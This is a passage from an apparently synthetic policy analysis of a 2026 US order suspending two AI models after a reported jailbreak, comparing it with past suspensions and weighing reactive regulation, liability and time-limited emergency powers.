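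Under the FRONTIER Act, he also would not have needed to mention nationality. He could have openly suspended the models for everyone and taken responsibility for it, or restricted only cybersecurity work and let hospitals and office workers keep using Fable 5. If he relied on secret intelligence about a China-linked group, he would have had to share it at a hearing, because the bill has no exception for classified information.

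The models might not have returned any sooner. If Anthropic had applied that night to have the order lifted, Lutnick's answer would have been due on 26 June, the day he actually let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. A hearing decision could have taken until 12 July. Without a final order, the suspension could have lasted until 19 July if Anthropic had asked for that hearing at once, and until 27 July if it had not. Lutnick withdrew the real order on 30 June, after the new classifier was ready, and a provisional order would presumably have ended at about the same time for the same reason.

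Lutnick might still have preferred export control. In his letter, he cited foreign military intelligence as the danger, and the FRONTIER Act bars other procedures only when an official acts substantially because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic could have cited Sacks's public comments about a cyberweapon as evidence that catastrophic risk was the real reason. It could have made that argument in court immediately, because the Act delays judicial review of provisional orders but not of attempts to evade the Act. The company could therefore have reached a judge sooner if Lutnick had ignored the new procedure than if he had followed it.

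Customers would have gained little. Only the developer can request a hearing or apply to have an order lifted. Legion LegalTech sued eleven days after the shutdown, when a provisional order would still have been in force. A judge would have had to dismiss a challenge to that order without considering whether it was lawful.

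## Acting after a finding compared with standards set in advance

Most of the American bills would set rules in advance for who may switch off a model and on what terms. The table compares eight past suspensions, some of them made under rules of that kind.

| Case | Who made the finding | Evidence published | Legal basis | Notice | Scope | Duration | Exit condition | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
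| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US, 2026 | Amazon | None by Amazon or the government | Export control | About four hours from the first call | Foreigners; in effect everyone | 18 days | None at first; later a fix and commitments | Very limited; one customer sued |
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Regulator, after press coverage and a breach | Reasons in the order | Privacy law | None | Data of people in Italy; OpenAI blocked the country | 4 weeks | Seven conditions, set on day 12 | Reply to regulator; courts |
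| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Regulator | Reasons in the order | Privacy law | Two days of questions | Data of people in Italy; website stayed up | Still in force in March 2026 | None listed | Courts |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Regulator, after press reports | Summary of findings | Recommendation | Agreed with the company | New downloads | 10 weeks | Compliance with privacy law | Company could refuse |
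| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | Press and users | Images already public | Rule on online content | None reported | Access to Grok | 3 weeks | Written assurances | None reported |
| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | Press and users | Images already public | Communications law | Two notices in eight days | Access to Grok | 12 days | "Effective" safeguards, undefined | None reported |
| Cruise, California, 2023 | DMV, after a tip from another agency | Facts in the order | Permit rules | None | Driverless cars in the state | Permit never regained | Fix that satisfies the DMV | Hearing within 21 days of request |
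| Waymo, California, 2026 | DMV, after incidents on the road | Grounds made public | Permit rules | None | Freeways only | In force in mid-November | Proof that cars handle road works and emergency vehicles | Hearing within 21 days of request |

Only the June order relied on another company's technical evidence. In the other cases, officials investigated the problem themselves or could see it on a public website. Outsiders could therefore check most of the reasons in those cases, but for the June order they had to trust either Anthropic's account or the government's.

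In all eight cases, officials acted without asking a judge first, and no court is known to have ruled on any of the measures since. Companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Cruise and Waymo, often went further than officials required.

Rules set in advance did not make the suspensions shorter. Cruise faced some of the most detailed rules and never regained its permit, while Lutnick lifted the June order after 18 days. The rules helped in other ways, by giving Cruise a right to a hearing and letting Waymo keep its city service. Eight well-publicised cases involving such different products can't support a much more detailed comparison.

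Few governments have set rules in advance for shutting down AI systems. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only seven with a binding requirement about stopping a system. Of those seven, only the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, through its recall power.

### The argument against acting without a threshold

Critics of the June order argue that because no safeguard is perfect, any finding could justify a shutdown if there is no published threshold. They say officials would then choose which companies to shut down, and companies would be unable to plan.

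No AI model has perfect safeguards, but this rules out only a standard that requires a model to have no jailbreaks at all. No car or aircraft is perfectly safe either, and regulators still suspend some of them while leaving the rest in use.

On the night of the order, Anthropic wrote that the government's standard, applied across the industry, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". That was an exaggeration, because officials seem to have had an unwritten threshold. An administration official told Axios that they did not view other models as national security threats, so they would presumably have tolerated the same jailbreak in a weaker model. But because the threshold was unwritten, developers could not check whether their next model would cross it.

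A judge can restrain officials even if they have no numerical threshold to follow. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster in 2010, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. Perez recounts that a federal judge blocked this "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. If Congress had not exempted export controls from most judicial review, a judge might similarly have asked Lutnick why a jailbreak involving simple flaws justified withdrawing two models. The second premise is therefore largely right about the June order but not about reactive regulation in general.

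The evidence that officials enforced selectively is mixed. They soon asked OpenAI to hold back a model too, but The Decoder reports that they were bothered by what they saw as Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" about the release. Without a written threshold, nobody can establish whether they would have treated a more agreeable company differently.

Officials also deal with whatever dangers they happen to notice and miss those that developers manage to conceal, which Leicht and Phillips-Robins call "governance by streetlight". A published standard doesn't solve this problem. California had detailed rules for driverless cars, but its officials still learned from social media that the cars were stalling in traffic.

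Inaction may be the more common failure. Perez had two AI models classify 1,213 reported incidents in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. In about 80% of them, nothing stopped the system. The figure is rough because the two models initially disagreed in a fifth of cases about what, if anything, had stopped the system. Many of the incidents also may not have warranted a stop. Still, the figure suggests that most companies keep a harmful product running. A published standard would at least let a company whose model was shut down point to a rival's model that had the same flaw but stayed online.

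Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that when courts make mistakes, companies can't predict what they will owe and avoid some activities that would benefit society. Safety standards set in advance can reduce that risk. Their theory is about lawsuits, but it also applies to officials who act by export letter, since their decisions are at least as hard to predict as a judge's.

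Developers kept releasing models after June, however. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 by 9 July, according to a news report that Perez cites. A person familiar with the June order told Axios that it was "a de-facto licensing regime" and that "companies will not screw with the White House". A large developer can plan for such a regime by staying on good terms with officials, though this does nothing for safety and isn't an option for a small customer such as Legion LegalTech.

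The administration had been planning its own threshold. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* points out that President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave officials 60 days to decide which models had hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Lutnick acted after ten days. The threshold would have sorted models by ability without specifying how severe a jailbreak had to be to warrant action. The testing process was also to be classified, so companies could not have planned around it.

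Krikorian wants a threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks on it. Of these, only writing a good threshold requires officials to predict future dangers, so a government could adopt the other three now, while experts continue to argue about how severe a jailbreak must be to justify a shutdown.

### The case for reacting

Rules written in advance can become outdated. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that legal thresholds based on a model's characteristics failed to anticipate reasoning models, which improve their answers by working longer on each problem. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major law or bill of the time assumed that progress came mainly from larger training runs. The EU's computing threshold still covers many models, but the number above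 it doesn't show how many dangerous models fall below it.

A regulator with good advance standards still needs an emergency power, because some dangers appear only in use. Amazon's researchers found their technique within days of Fable 5's launch, after thousands of hours of official and private testing. Aviation has a similar problem, even though its advance standards are among the strictest anywhere. American regulators had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed. China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, and the US Federal Aviation Administration followed two days later, before anyone had established the cause. The agency set no date for the aircraft's return, but it later specified the corrections each aircraft needed and lifted the ban in November 2020.

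Delay can also have drawbacks, but they aren't always a reason to wait for a finding. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that a few weeks' warning about Mythos may have been enough for software companies to repair their code, while vaccines and stockpiles against a biological attack take much longer to prepare. Acting after a finding works best when the provider still hosts the model and defenders can repair the weakness quickly.

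### Collingridge and the timing of control

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to control a new technology. At first, people can control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. Manufacturers could easily have changed its design in 1908, but nobody could foresee how much it would pollute the air.

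*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that it is real but seldom disabling. Regulators did well when they already understood how a harm came about, even if the technology was new. They also did well with nuclear power and aviation, where competent organisations ran the dangerous systems and built in several layers of protection. They had more trouble with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits general-purpose AI models. On this view, hacking is one of the easier AI risks to regulate, because security specialists have long understood how attackers exploit software flaws.

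The second half of the dilemma is also weaker for hosted models, because a provider can withdraw one as quickly after a year as after three days. Withdrawal becomes more disruptive over time, as users build products and working habits around the model. Officials in June acted when the disruption was relatively small, but they knew very little about the danger. Officials cannot suspend a model whose weights have been published, but for a hosted model, a short early suspension can be a good way out of this difficulty if they use the time to find out what the flaw allows.

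### Shavell on safety rules and liability

A government could also leave a model online and rely on lawsuits to make its developer pay for any harm. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Shavell (1983) identified four considerations for choosing between liability and safety regulation:

- **Knowledge.** Liability leaves decisions to the company, which is an advantage if the company understands the risk better than officials do. Developers usually understand their models better, though an outside finding narrows the gap.
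- **Ability to pay.** A company that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. A large developer could probably pay for a billion-dollar cyberattack but not for a pandemic.
- **Chance of a lawsuit.** Victims of a hack may never learn which model the attacker used, so they may never sue its developer.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts deal with liability only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to supervise companies all the time.

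"Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (Shavell, 1984) compares lawsuits after harm with safety rules set in advance. It considers four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and administrative costs. The second and third favour regulation of models with serious hacking or biological abilities, since the harm could exceed what a developer can pay and be hard to trace. Suspending a model after a safety finding has some of the advantages of both approaches. Officials can act before anyone is hurt, but need to do so only when somebody reports a danger. However, they must judge unfamiliar technical evidence very quickly.

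*Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites scholars who prefer advance rules because they can prevent harm, while a lawsuit may only compensate for it. This is a good argument against relying on liability alone, but a weaker one against suspension, which can also prevent harm.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) concludes that it is generally best to combine liability and regulation, because regulators lack knowledge and some companies will escape suit or be unable to pay. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that complying with a standard should sometimes protect a company from liability altogether.

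Extending that protection to suspensions of AI models would be risky. If passing government tests before launch protected a model from suspension, officials could not suspend it even after a far worse finding than Amazon's. They could reasonably give a developer with a good record a narrower order or more time to make repairs instead.

How well suspensions work is an empirical question, and there is little evidence on it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classified the responses that the media reported in 6,893 entries from incident databases, including restrictions on a system, legal action and denial, but did not measure whether any response reduced harm. In June, officials and Anthropic's executives had to argue by telephone about when to cut off access to a model or return to an earlier version. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for tested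 playbooks to help companies and regulators make these decisions.

### Effects on reporting and care

The June order may discourage companies from reporting dangers. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that if a developer found dangerous biological abilities in its next model, its executives might hesitate to tell the government. Outside finders also have reason to hesitate, since Amazon's cloud service lost a product because of Amazon's own warning. A business that depends on a model has even less reason to report a flaw in it. Nobody has published evidence that reports have fallen, and unreported findings would be hard to count.

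Lawmakers can make reporting compulsory. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a US House draft from Representative Nathaniel Moran, would require certain developers to report incidents to the Commerce Secretary. Because the Secretary signed the June letter, developers may be tempted to interpret the duty narrowly. They could also test less to have less to report, so a reporting duty works better alongside a duty to test.

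*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends blame-free reviews after an emergency, because the people closest to the event will then be more honest. A government could apply the same idea to jailbreaks by promising to count quick reporting in the developer's favour. If managers stay silent, employees are another source of information. Perez notes that California and Connecticut now forbid frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities.

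Rivals have an incentive to complain, because a complaint takes little effort and could take a competitor's best model offline for weeks. Officials can guard against this by trying the same task on the rival's own model. If that model gives the same help, the complaint is much weaker.

Fear of a shutdown could make developers more careful, but the effect depends on what kind of care officials reward. A developer might strengthen its safeguards, but it might also block more harmless requests or give less access to outside testers, whose findings could embarrass it. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch. The government still shut the model down over a flaw, with no rule for judging how severe it was, so competitors may conclude that extra care offers little protection. Published criteria that took safeguards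 into account would give them a better reason to strengthen their own.

### A worked example

Before suspending a model, officials could compare the harm they would prevent with the harm they would cause. A simple rule is to suspend if

p × H × (1 − a) > C

Here p is the chance of serious misuse during the period, H is the harm that misuse would do, and a is the share of that harm attackers could cause with other models. C is the harm the suspension itself would do, including the loss of the model for defence.

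The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose officials are considering a two-week suspension. They put p at 2% and H at $5 billion, so the expected harm is $100 million. They estimate C at $40 million.

| Share attainable with other models (a) | Harm prevented | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $5 million | Keep the model online |
| 0.8 | $20 million | Keep the model online |
| 0.6 | $40 million | Evenly balanced |
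| 0.3 | $70 million | Suspend |
| 0 | $100 million | Suspend |

The decision reverses at a = 0.6, although the chance and scale of an attack are the same in every row. In June, Anthropic's tests on other models implied that a was close to 1, while officials' reading of the bypass implied it was much lower.

Officials often won't know a. Suppose they think it equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.2. On average, a two-week suspension would prevent $42.5 million of harm, only $2.5 million more than it costs. It would be much better to suspend the model for two days, test it and then decide whether to continue. If the risks and costs are spread evenly over the two weeks and the test is accurate, the expected gain rises to $17.5 million, because officials can restore the model if a turns out to be 0.95.

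Testing the model while it stayed online would be worth almost as much, about $17.1 million, so nearly all the benefit comes from the test. Taking the model offline during the test makes sense if attackers are likely to use the flaw immediately, but not if the sudden withdrawal would cause most of the damage.

The loss to defenders is especially hard to estimate. Krikorian reports that by late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and that maintainers had patched 97 of those flaws. Nearly 1,500 known flaws were still unpatched, so two weeks without a tool for finding more might do those projects little harm. The harm would be greater if they also used the model to write the repairs.

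A rule that suspends a model only when the harm prevented exceeds the cost can fail when several models share a danger. Suppose two models could give attackers exactly the same help. Suspending only one would prevent no harm, because attackers would switch to the other. If officials applied the rule to each model separately, they would therefore suspend neither, even though suspending both would prevent $100 million of harm and cost $80 million. Officials need to apply the rule to the group as well as to each model.

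### An emergency power with limits

A government can keep the power to act quickly and still set its terms in advance. Perez proposes that every emergency order should state its reasons, what would end it and who can certify that, and should expire after a short period unless officials show a fresh need for it. The people affected would also get a prompt review. The US Clean Air Act already has a similar time limit, letting the environmental regulator issue an emergency order for up to 60 days when it isn't practicable to sue first.

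Neither of the detailed House bills has all these features. The FRONTIER Act does not provide for prompt court review, and the AI Kill Switch Act sets no time limit.

The government would first publish criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is and the usual response to each level of severity. When a report came in, officials could immediately order a restriction on the dangerous use. Testers independent of both the developer and the finder would then have a few days to repeat the technique and compare the results with those from other models. The order might lapse after 14 days unless those tests justified renewing it. A judge could hear the developer and its customers within the first week, while the order stayed in force.

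Dario Amodei had called for the government to have a similar power shortly before it used a much cruder one on his company. In an essay from early June, quoted by Forecast International, he proposed limiting the power to cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with protection against political favouritism.

Published criteria would still leave room for guesswork, because an official who wants to suspend a model could assume a high chance of disaster. Developers would also learn the limits and might design their safeguards to stay just inside them.

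Officials can get around a time limit by issuing another order. In the drilling case, the Interior Department withdrew its moratorium after the judge blocked it, then imposed a second one with the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt, because the judge had blocked only the first. Some of the damage from an order may also continue after it ends. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

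Prompt review is hard to do well. A judge who has a week to assess technical evidence and secret intelligence will probably defer to the government, and a two-week order may expire before any appeal. A suspension could also be dangerous if hospitals or utilities depended on the model. Perez would require such institutions to be able to maintain a minimum service without AI, which would make a suspension less dangerous but leave them paying for backup systems they may never use.

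The design would also cover only formal orders. Officials who telephone a company and ask it to hold back a model don't have to give written reasons or set an expiry date. Congress could require them to record and later publish these requests, but that requirement would be hard to enforce if the company also preferred to keep the conversation private.
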